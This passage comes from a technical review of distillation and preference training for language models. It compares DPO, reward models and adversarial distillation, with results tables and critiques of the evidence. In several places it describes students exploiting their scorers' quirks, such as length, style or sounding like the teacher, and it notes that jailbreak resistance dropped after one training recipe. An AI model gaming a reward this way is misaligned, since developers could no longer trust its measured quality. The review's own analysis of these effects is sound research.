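Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3 models throughout. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, a 1-billion-parameter student scored 61.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Keeping only the solutions that agreed with the vote raised this to 61.4%, and the full method raised it to 64.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student went from 79.8% to 83.0%, above the teacher's 81.0%. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of professional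 knowledge, where the 1-billion-parameter student rose from 22.6% to 32.0% with the smaller teacher, even though that teacher gave no reliable answer to nearly half the questions. The researchers suggest that the student had learned little from fine-tuning there, so it had more to gain.

The reward model was better at recognising the teacher than at recognising correct answers. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, it distinguished the teacher's correct solutions from the student's correct ones 94% of the time, but the student's correct solutions from its incorrect ones only 68% of the time. The first figure was higher than the second in seven of the eight combinations tested. A student could therefore raise its score by sounding like the teacher, though the cap on wrong answers in step 4 probably does a lot to limit the harm. The experiments had no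 control in which the student was rewarded only for agreeing with the vote, so we can't tell how much the reward model's ranking adds.

In one ablation, the reward model trained only on the teacher's solutions, and the student scored 62.9% on GSM8K, 1.2 points less than with the usual mix. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model works better if its training data includes writing like the student's. This is plausible, but with about 1,300 test questions, the difference could be due to chance, or to the ablation also removing the preference part of the reward model's loss.

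### Ranking by search results

When a task has a measurable result, that result can be used to rank the answers. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short passages that a search engine adds to a user's query. The 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote two passages for each of 8,000 English queries, one with examples in its prompt and one without. Li and Zhou ran a search with each passage and marked the one with the higher nDCG@10 score as chosen. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

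The teacher wrote both answers, so a rule based on who wrote them could not have ranked them. A rule based on the prompt could have, but it would have been unreliable, because the passages written with examples did better on average on the 2019 and 2020 editions of a standard search test and worse on the 2021 edition.

After fine-tuning on the teacher's passages, DPO on the ranked pairs added 1.3, 1.2 and 3.6 points (hundredths of nDCG@10) on the three editions, and 1.2 points on a Chinese test. Only the gain of 3.6 points was statistically significant, but the English tests have just 43 to 54 queries each, so the lack of significance isn't strong evidence against the smaller gains. With a different teacher, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the student's passages scored 0.660 on the 2019 test and the teacher's best set scored 0.652. Li and Zhou sensibly don't claim that the student had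 become the better writer, since it had been trained for the search measure and the teacher hadn't.

This ranking still depends on human judgement, because nDCG@10 is calculated from records of which documents are relevant. But those records are about documents, so developers can reuse them for any number of new passages.

### Errors that pass from the scorer to the student

PAD provides the clearest evidence that a student's progress depends on the quality of its scorer. Without the multiple-choice part of the score, the Gemma student's gain from graded preferences fell from 10.1 points to 2.1. The teacher's log-probabilities alone are a poor guide to quality because they favour common phrasing. Gu and colleagues point out that "pros and cons" is likelier than "cons and pros" but means the same. They also tried asking the teacher whether each answer was correct. This score matched human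 choices on 61% of test pairs, compared with 68% for the multiple-choice score, and the student's win rate was 44.1% instead of 49.6%. In this experiment, the choice of scorer mattered more than the choice between a ranking and graded preferences.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma as the scorer, the Llama student's win rate after PAD rose from 33.6% to 52.0%. The student wrote all the answers in both cases. The gain is hard to explain because Gemma's multiple-choice scores agreed with people only slightly more often than Llama's, 68% against 66%. Gu and colleagues attribute it to a stronger teacher. Gemma's preferences may also happen to be closer to the judge's, which agreement with people doesn't measure.

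Errors can also grow as they pass from one model to another. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers from different models, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on its choices. They tested both GPT-4o and the reward model on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. GPT-4o was right on 84% of the easy comparisons and 48% of the hard ones, while the reward model was right on 92% and 14%. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model was mostly picking the more elaborate answer, and did so far more than GPT-4o. Presumably style had predicted GPT-4o's choices well in the training pairs and was easier to learn than substance.

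To address this, Zhou and colleagues have the teacher lightly edit a rejected answer into a better one, so that the two differ mainly in quality. They train the reward model on the size of the gap between the teacher's scores. This raised accuracy on the hard comparisons to 32%, which is still worse than guessing, and raised the average on another test, RewardBench, from 70.3 to 79.5. A simpler method that added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss reached only 70.4 on RewardBench, so training on how much better an answer is doesn't help much by itself.

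The student may also inherit a preference for longer answers from its teacher. Before PAD, the Gemma student's win rate was 42.0% without the adjustment for length and 39.5% with it. After PAD, it was 59.5% without the adjustment and 49.6% with it. The wider gap suggests that the student's answers had become longer, and the teacher's multiple-choice score favoured the longer answer in 65% of test pairs. People often like fuller answers too, so this preference isn't necessarily an error.

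*InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data for search, describes the scores used in CPO as an objective metric. They are objective only in that the same translation always gets the same score. The scores come from a trained quality-estimation model, and a student can learn that model's consistent mistakes.

### Grading by the same or a related scorer

A student that has learned its scorer's quirks will seem to have improved if the same scorer grades it. This probably happened in the T5 summarisation experiment described earlier.

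Xu and colleagues looked for this problem in translation. They rebuilt the training pairs using one scorer at a time and graded each student with both. For translation out of English, the gain on KIWI-XXL was 3.2 points when KIWI-XXL had ranked the pairs and 2.8 when XCOMET had. The gain on XCOMET was 1.3 points with XCOMET's ranking and 1.2 with KIWI-XXL's. On each scorer, the student trained on that scorer's ranking gained slightly more. This check can't detect preferences that the two scorers share, and they belong to the same family of models. Scores on BLEURT, a measure from outside that family, also rose, by 0.8 points into English and 1.0 out of it.

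The best evidence that CPO improved translation, at least from Chinese to English, comes from human ratings. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from before and after CPO, without knowing which was which. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a six-point scale. The new translation was better in 37.5% of cases, the old one was better in 22.2%, and the rest were ties.

In translation from English, ALMA's score on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the human reference, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 while its quality-estimation scores rose. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is outdated for strong models. A model that stops copying the reference's wording should also lose some BLEU. This may fully explain the drop, but they didn't run a human test where the measures disagreed most. Human ratings of translations into Czech or Chinese, where BLEU fell by about six points, would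 have been more convincing. They also argue that gaming the scorers can't be easy, since DPO and plain fine-tuning on the same data sometimes lowered the scores. This argument is weak, because a loss that helps the model learn more from the pairs can also help it learn more of the scorers' quirks.

In chat experiments, the judge often overlaps more with the models used in training. GPT-4 ranked Zephyr's training answers and also judged its main chat benchmarks. In PAD, the judge came from the same family as the Llama teacher, although the gains were smaller with that teacher. Gao and colleagues kept selection and grading further apart by using a reward model to choose checkpoints and GPT-4 to grade the results.

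Li and Zhou could run an easier check by changing the search engine. Their preference pairs came from BM25, which matches words. With a search engine that compares meanings, DPO still added 2.2 points on the 2019 test and 0.8 on the 2020 test. Neither gain was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the student had learned to exploit BM25 alone.

### Filtering out near-ties

Scorers are least reliable when two answers are about equally good. Suppose the error in a scorer's estimate of the gap between two answers has a standard deviation of one point. The scorer then picks the worse answer 42% of the time if the true gap is 0.2 points, but only 2% of the time if it is two points. Dropping pairs with a small measured gap should therefore remove many wrong labels and few useful ones.

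The filter is common. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, and Zhou and colleagues required a minimum score gap and a minimum amount of editing. Xu and colleagues took the best and worst of several answers, which has a similar effect. None of these studies compared results with and without the filter.

Li and Zhou kept a pair only if its two passages differed in nDCG@10 by at least a set threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The student did best at 0.01 and slightly worse at the higher thresholds, which left far fewer pairs. But all four results were between 0.650 and 0.654 on a test with 43 queries, so the threshold made almost no difference. In preliminary tests, Gu and colleagues found that splitting each list of four answers into many pairs, including close ones, did not noticeably improve on using only the best and worst answers.

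So near-ties seem to add little, and dropping them mainly saves training time. The earlier simulations in which filtering helped had much noisier labels, with the errors concentrated on close pairs. PAD's graded preferences are an alternative to filtering because a near-tie stays in the data as a preference close to 50%.

Filtering by score gap does not correct a scorer's consistent biases and can make their effect worse. If a scorer gives two extra points to any answer with bullet points, a worse answer that has them can score well above a better one that doesn't. The filter keeps that pair and drops one with a small but correct gap. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of many answers carries the same risk, because the answers with the most extreme scores include those that the scorer has misjudged most.

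## Experiments that change one half of the pair

Relabelling a pair changes which of its two texts is preferred. Developers can also replace one text and keep the labels, which tests what the student learns from each half. They have more options for the rejected text, since almost any model can write a worse answer but good answers have to come from a strong teacher. The student's own answers seem the natural choice because they contain the habits that training should remove.

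### The student's own answers in SODA

Chen and colleagues tested this choice on about 192,000 chat prompts that GPT-5-Chat had answered. They paired each answer with one from the student before any fine-tuning, and ran DPO on these pairs after the warm-up. GPT-4o graded each student by writing its own answer to every test prompt and rating both answers from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined rating, so 50 means the student was rated equal to GPT-4o.

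The first figure in each table cell is the score on held-out prompts from the same collection, and the second is the average over three outside sets. Chi and colleagues proposed GAD (generative adversarial distillation) as an improvement on SeqKD.

| Student | Untouched | SeqKD | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 | 49.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 | 51.5 / 50.6 |
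| Llama-3.2, 3B | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 | 49.1 / 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 | 51.8 / 51.1 |

SODA beat SeqKD by an average of 1.9 points on the held-out prompts and 2.4 on the outside test sets. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on eight H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD.

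These leads are less certain than they look, because Chen and colleagues copied the SeqKD and GAD scores from Chi and colleagues' paper. Chi and colleagues sampled their students' answers at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness, while Chen and colleagues always took the most probable next token. SODA's warm-up also used batches of 32 prompts where SeqKD used 256, so SODA's students received about eight times as many updates before DPO began. However, Chi and colleagues picked the checkpoints with the best GPT-4o scores, which would favor the older results. Scoring SODA's students between the warm-up and DPO would have shown how much DPO added.

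### How GAD turns source labels into a reward

GAD uses the same source labels as SODA, but it keeps making new pairs as the student changes. It works as follows:

1. Copy the student and add a layer that outputs one number. This copy is the discriminator. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
2. Have the current student write eight answers to each prompt.
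3. Use the discriminator's scores as rewards. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes the answers that score above the average of their group of eight more likely, and the others less likely.
4. Train the discriminator on the new answers, again with the teacher's ranked first, and return to step 2.

The discriminator is trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, but the preferred response is the one the teacher wrote, not the one a person chose. If the student always opens with "Certainly!" and the teacher never does, the discriminator will penalise that opening. Once the student stops doing this, the discriminator has to rely on some other difference. Updating the discriminator keeps the reward useful, since a student trained against a frozen one soon learned to exploit it.

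The student and discriminator have to be well matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below SeqKD. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Some of GAD's lead may come from length. On the held-out prompts, the smallest Qwen student averaged 438 tokens after GAD and 318 after SeqKD, while the teacher averaged 329. The judge's instructions include "level of detail" among the qualities to reward. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons, but people tend to like fuller answers too.

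Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, addressed a different weakness, the discriminator's forgetting of past errors. If the student stops making an error for a while, that error disappears from the discriminator's training data, and the student can return to it without being penalized. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 training steps, while the student still trained only on fresh answers. Across two students and three judges, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD.

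Ma and colleagues also reran GAD and SeqKD, which independently checks the original result. For the Llama student, GAD led SeqKD by 1.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the judge. For the Qwen student, the lead was 1.9 points with a Gemma judge but only 0.5 and 0.1 with two Qwen judges, compared with about 1.7 in the original paper.

The authorship reward helped very little on competition mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved 24.2% of the AIME 2024 problems before training and 27.5% after GAD with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a gain of one problem out of 30. A discriminator can learn to recognise GPT-5.2's prose without learning whether a proof is right. The student reached 62.5% when the teacher graded the student's answers, and 65.0% when the teacher first wrote a list of criteria, based on how its own answers differed from the student's,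 and then checked each answer against them. All three methods used the same reinforcement learning recipe, so the reward must account for most of the difference.

### Which rejected answers worked in chat

Chen and colleagues argue that the rejected answers must come from the student being trained, because training against other bad answers wastes effort on text the student would never write. They tested two other sources of rejected answers on the two smallest students, and tried replacing the student's original answers with new ones partway through training.

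| Source of the rejected answers | Qwen, 3B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched student | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Untouched student from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Student, resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student, resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| No pairs (SeqKD) | 47.5 | 47.6 |

The student's own answers worked best as the rejected answers, but Chen and colleagues compared them only with weak alternatives. They got poor answers from GPT-4o-mini by sampling at a high temperature and cutting the text short, so a student could tell the pair apart by noticing that one answer stops mid-sentence. The model from another family was about the same size as the student, and they did not try a smaller model from the student's own family.

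The harm from resampling is more surprising, since fresh answers show the student's current mistakes. Chen and colleagues explain that the improved student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the contrast weakens. There is also a mathematical reason, which Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out for the case where the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current student. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, and the update follows $\nabla \log \pi(y_c) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r)$. If the rejected answers are samples from $\pi$ itself, the average of the second term is

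$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The pushes away from the individual answers cancel out because a model's probabilities add up to one. This leaves the push towards the chosen answers, which is SeqKD. Pan and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is small, later steps also stay close to SeqKD plus a term that keeps the model near its reference. The pushes away from answers saved from before the warm-up don't cancel out, because the student has changed since it wrote them.

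SODA's figures fit this account well. With resampling at step 200, both students scored within 0.3 points of SeqKD. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with constantly refreshed rejected answers reached 37.6% and plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers reached 35.8%, both up from 12.7%. With fewer prompts, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

### Smaller models' mistakes in code and mathematics

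*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026), which shares four authors with SODA, reported nearly the opposite result. It followed SODA's two stages but trained Qwen2.5 students of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. The students first imitated GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. They were then trained with DPO on 24,248 new problems, each with a GPT-4o solution that passed the problem's unit tests and a rejected program that failed at least one. For a given student, only the source of the rejected programs varied.

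The table gives the percentage of programs that passed, averaged over four samples for each of 5,000 held-out problems. In the continued fine-tuning column, the student was trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to the new problems, with no rejected programs.

| Student | Untouched | SeqKD | Continued fine-tuning | DPO, smaller Qwen models' failures | DPO, untouched student's failures | DPO, fine-tuned student's failures |
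|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.9 | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 50.4 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 56.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 59.8 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

In all 18 combinations tested, failures from a smaller model worked better than both versions of the student's own failures. The smallest source model, with half a billion parameters, worked about as well as any, even for the largest student. For the two smallest students, DPO on their own failures was worse than skipping DPO. Failures from Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters also worked better than the student's own in all nine code comparisons, so the better source didn't have to come from the student's model family.

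Cai and colleagues then mixed the two sources for the 14-billion-parameter student. As the share of failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the pass rate rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. More than half of this improvement came from replacing the first quarter of the student's failures. A similar series with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.58% in the same all-student condition, so the variation between runs looks small compared with the effect.

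The mathematics results are weaker. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the best smaller source beat the student's own failures at every student size on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. But for the largest student, three of the four smaller Qwen models were slightly worse sources than its own failures. Its scores were all between 91.5% and 92.7%, which left little room to improve.

### A bound on what a rejected answer can teach

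To explain these results, Cai and colleagues analysed a simplified version of DPO. In their model, each answer has a fixed list of features, and training changes only the weight the student gives each feature. Real networks behave roughly this way over a short stretch of training. Features that the chosen and rejected answers share cancel out, so the student learns only from the features on which the two answers differ.

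Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. One failed program returns the smallest number instead, so the pair teaches the student to prefer the largest. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is bigger, and fails only when every number is negative. This program and the correct one both look for the largest number, so the pair teaches nothing about that step. A strong student's failures may often be nearly correct in this way.

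For each rejected answer, Cai and colleagues ask how far using it, in place of some standard alternative, would move the first update in the direction that most improves task success. Let $a$ be the average size of this movement for a given source, and $c$ the fraction of it that points the wrong way. The gain in task success over training with the alternative is then

$$G \;\geq\; K\,a\,(1-2c) - E,$$

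where $K$ grows in proportion to the amount of training and $E$, which covers the errors of the simplification, grows with its square. A good source therefore moves the student a lot and mostly in a helpful direction. The factor $1-2c$ has the same form as the one for randomly reversed labels, and nothing is left when $c$ reaches one half.

Cai and colleagues used the bound to choose experiments, though the experiments would be just as informative without it. They needed extra assumptions to predict each result. The bound does not predict that smaller models will be better sources, since nobody can observe $a$ or $c$ directly.

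### What the rejected half has to contain

One set of experiments removed more and more of what a rejected program contains. The first paired each failed program with the wrong problem, renaming its main function so that the mismatch wasn't trivial and checking that the program still failed. The second shuffled the program's tokens, which leaves the vocabulary of code but no working program. The third replaced the program with gibberish of the same length.

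| Rejected text | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (continued fine-tuning) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Failed program for another problem, shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Failed program for another problem, intact | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Failed program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Gibberish added almost nothing for any student but the smallest. Programs written for the wrong problem produced between half and all of the gain over continued fine-tuning, depending on the student. This is odd if DPO learns from comparisons, because a correct sorting function and a broken date parser don't answer the same problem. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the student write less like a weak programmer in general. Even the shuffled programs beat gibberish at every scale, though by only 0.5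 to 0.7 points.

Cai and colleagues also suspected that rejected answers work better when the fine-tuned student assigns them low probability. Across sources, higher average likelihood correlated with a lower pass rate, with coefficients from −0.75 to −0.97. To test this directly, they drew eight failed programs per problem from each source and built one training set from the less likely programs and another from the more likely ones. The programs picked for a given problem had to pass the same fraction of its tests and be of similar length. The less likely programs worked better for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

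So likelihood matters, but it explains only a small part of the difference between sources, and something else about the smaller models' mistakes must matter more. The 14-billion-parameter student's own failures, chosen to be unlikely, gave a pass rate of 59.9%. Failures from smaller models, chosen to be likely, gave 61.5% to 62.8%, even though the student assigned most of those programs a higher likelihood than its own. In the original comparison, the untouched student and the 7-billion-parameter model produced failures of almost equal likelihood, yet the pass rates differed by two points.

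Likelihood displacement doesn't explain it either. The 14-billion-parameter student's log-probability for the chosen programs fell by 7 to 11 with every source of rejected programs, and the size of the drop was unrelated to the final pass rate.

### What could reconcile the two studies

SODA claims that rejected answers must come from the student, but Chen and colleagues tried too few alternatives to support so broad a claim. A small model could be the best source of rejected answers for chat as well. Students performed about as well as with plain imitation when the rejected answers were either poor answers from GPT-4o-mini or gibberish.

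The two studies conflict more directly on the use of the student's own answers. Both trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on pairs in which the rejected answer came from the unmodified student. The trained model scored 2.3 points higher than SeqKD in chat but 1.0 point lower in code.

Part of this conflict comes from how the students produced their test answers. Cai and colleagues mainly score four random samples per problem. They also report results from choosing the most probable token at every step, as in SODA, and by this measure the same student scored 58.9%, against 58.8% for SeqKD. The harm disappears, though there is still no benefit. At 72 billion parameters, training on the student's own failures gave 68.0% and 68.3% by this measure, and training on the smaller models' failures gave 68.1% to 68.6%. Training on its own failures seems mainly to have made the student more erratic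 when sampled, which still matters to developers who sample from their models.

The measures of success also differ. Unit tests don't measure tone, layout or thoroughness, and a chat student's habits are largely matters of these. Pushing a student away from its habits and towards those of GPT-5-Chat could raise its scores from GPT-4o without making any answer more correct. GAD's failure on competition mathematics fits this explanation. So does an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who replaced 10% of the rejected answers in a general chat dataset with the student's own. The score on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. But accuracy on school mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the benefit wasn't limited to the judge's scores.

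The requirement that every rejected program be wrong may also have made the student a worse source of rejected programs. Each source had to supply a failure for every one of the 24,248 problems. A 7-billion-parameter student solves about half of them, so some of its failures must be on problems it usually gets right, and these are probably near misses. A half-billion-parameter model fails in more ordinary ways. SODA did not have this requirement and used whatever the student wrote, right or wrong. Dropping the requirement here would not fix the problem, because many of the rejected programs would then be correct.

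These explanations are compatible, and the existing experiments can't distinguish between them. The most informative next test would be to rerun SODA on the same chat prompts with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the rejected answers.

### Changing the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues varied each half of the pair separately. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used pairs of them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had previously been fine-tuned only to imitate good answers. With 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when they changed the chosen answer from the fourth-best to the best and kept the worst as the rejected answer. When they kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. With 4,603 prompts from another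 dataset, the score ranged from 15.2% to 20.9% when they varied the chosen answer and from 19.2% to 20.9% when they varied the rejected one.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer largely determines what DPO can achieve, and that a wider quality gap helps mainly because the chosen answers are better. For a developer with a fixed budget, this favours paying for a better teacher over collecting worse rejected answers. But their experiments varied the rejected answer's quality score. When Cai and colleagues held the chosen program fixed and varied the source of the rejected one, results differed by up to nearly six points, so a low reward-model score does not identify a useful rejected answer.

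A good chosen answer also helps little if the student would have been unlikely to write it. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained five students of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on solutions that a teacher had written during its own reinforcement learning. Each pair contained two of the teacher's solutions, one that an automatic checker had marked correct and one it had marked incorrect. They compared DPO on these pairs with plain fine-tuning on correct solutions selected in the same way.

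DPO matched or beat fine-tuning for most students. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which stayed near its original accuracy on MATH-500. It also trailed fine-tuning for LFM2.5, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with one of the two teachers. These two students had given the teacher's correct solutions the lowest likelihoods. DPO's loss measures changes relative to the reference model, so training can reduce it by making an unlikely correct solution slightly more likely relative to the incorrect one, even if the student still never writes anything like it.

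Tiwari and colleagues gave the students a warm start by fine-tuning them on problems that the teacher always solved, then ran DPO on problems it solved only sometimes. The warm start raised Gemma's accuracy from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the three students that already assigned fairly high probability to the teacher's solutions, it changed accuracy by at most three points in either direction. Even with the warm start, Gemma did 4.7 points worse than when it was trained to imitate the correct solutions to which it assigned the highest probability. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the failure without a warm start is too large to be noise. PLaD, SODA and Cai and colleagues all fine-tuned the student on target answers before using any pairs, so they avoided this problem.

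### How much the comparison adds to imitation

Comparing a student trained on pairs with one that stopped after SeqKD overstates the benefit of the pairs, because the first student has also seen more good answers. A fairer control is a student that continues fine-tuning on the same chosen answers without the rejected ones.

Cai and colleagues ran this control on code. When the rejected programs came from smaller Qwen models, DPO beat continued fine-tuning by an average of 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter student, 1.3 at 14 billion, 0.7 at 32 billion and 2.1 at 72 billion. The comparison between chosen and rejected programs accounted for 8% to 29% of the total improvement over the untouched student, and imitation accounted for the rest. When the rejected programs came from the untouched student, DPO did worse than continued fine-tuning for the three smaller students (by 1.7, 1.3 and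 0.6 points) and better only for the largest (by 0.9).

Pan and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for general chat. Fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers alone raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 35.8%, and DPO with the worst answers rejected raised it to 36.5%, so the comparison accounted for about 3% of the gain. In the smaller dataset it accounted for about a quarter. The comparison mattered more on other tests. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on the UltraFeedback answers raised the score from 46.8% to 57.1%, and DPO raised it to 62.2%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, fine-tuning made no real difference and DPO added three points.

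SODA has no such control. One more epoch of imitation would probably have added little, since the warm-up had already gone through the same answers three times. The deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers can serve as a rough substitute if the students learned as little from them as Cai and colleagues' larger students learned from gibberish. Using the student's own answers instead raised the score by 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama, a little under half of each student's total gain. That share is larger than in Cai and colleagues' code experiments or on AlpacaEval, but it depends on one AI judge's verdict.

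## Open models trained on pairs ordered by model size

In most of the experiments so far, either the chosen answer came from a model far stronger than the student or the student wrote the rejected answer. The developers of several open models have dropped both conditions. They have two existing models, usually from one family, answer the same prompts, and they always mark the larger model's answer as chosen. The source label is therefore based on parameter count, and the student need not have written either answer.

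### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this approach in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write an answer as good as either. Training such a student to imitate the answers would only lower its quality towards theirs.

The first test used a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. But running DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The student went beyond both examples in each pair, as in the earlier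 case of bullet points and prose.

The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in their main experiment. To build Tülu 3's preference data, the institute had 22 models answer about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o score the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the 22 models and GPT-4o with two small models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and chat.

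| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o labels | Many models, most of them stronger | 63.0 |

The best small pair did as well as the original data (the 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much), even though GPT-4o had rated the chosen answers in the original data clearly higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98. Both students gained over 20 points on AlpacaEval, but they also tie without it, each gaining about 4.3 points on average. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the student, the same small pair raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, and that model's own judged data raised it to 54.8.

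Geng and colleagues describe the chosen answers as no better than the student's, which is true only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the student 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, is a fairer example because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on it and the student 76.0. Slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, show that imitating the Llama answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, while DPO with those answers chosen and the 1-billion-parameter model's rejected raised it to 81.5.

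### Source labels and GPT-4o labels on the same answers

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the best small dataset. This changed only the order of some pairs, not the texts, so it is the closest direct comparison of source labels and judge labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o was always right, 19.5% of the source labels were wrong and the average training update was about 61% of its full size.

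The student averaged 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the source labels, even though GPT-4o had corrected so many errors. GPT-4o's labels gave better results on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but worse results on MATH (40.6 against 42.6) and AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval 2 result to length. GPT-4o tends to favour longer answers, and the student trained on its labels wrote about 200 more characters per answer, which AlpacaEval 2 penalises.

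Using GPT-4o's verdicts on the disputed pairs didn't improve the average, and there are several possible explanations. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, so their order mattered little. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. Or the source labels may already have been good enough to produce most of the available gain.

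The size rule can also favour the wrong model across a whole skill. Tülu-3-8B-SFT resisted 90.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. After training on the best small pair, it resisted 74.7%. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the labels favoured the worse model on this skill. That can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell to 79.1% with the original Tülu 3 data and to 82.0% with the Llama pair, whose larger model was more resistant than its smaller one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are responsible.

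### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale, and they used these ratings to calculate the average quality gap for each pairing. Larger gaps improved the student more, up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little.

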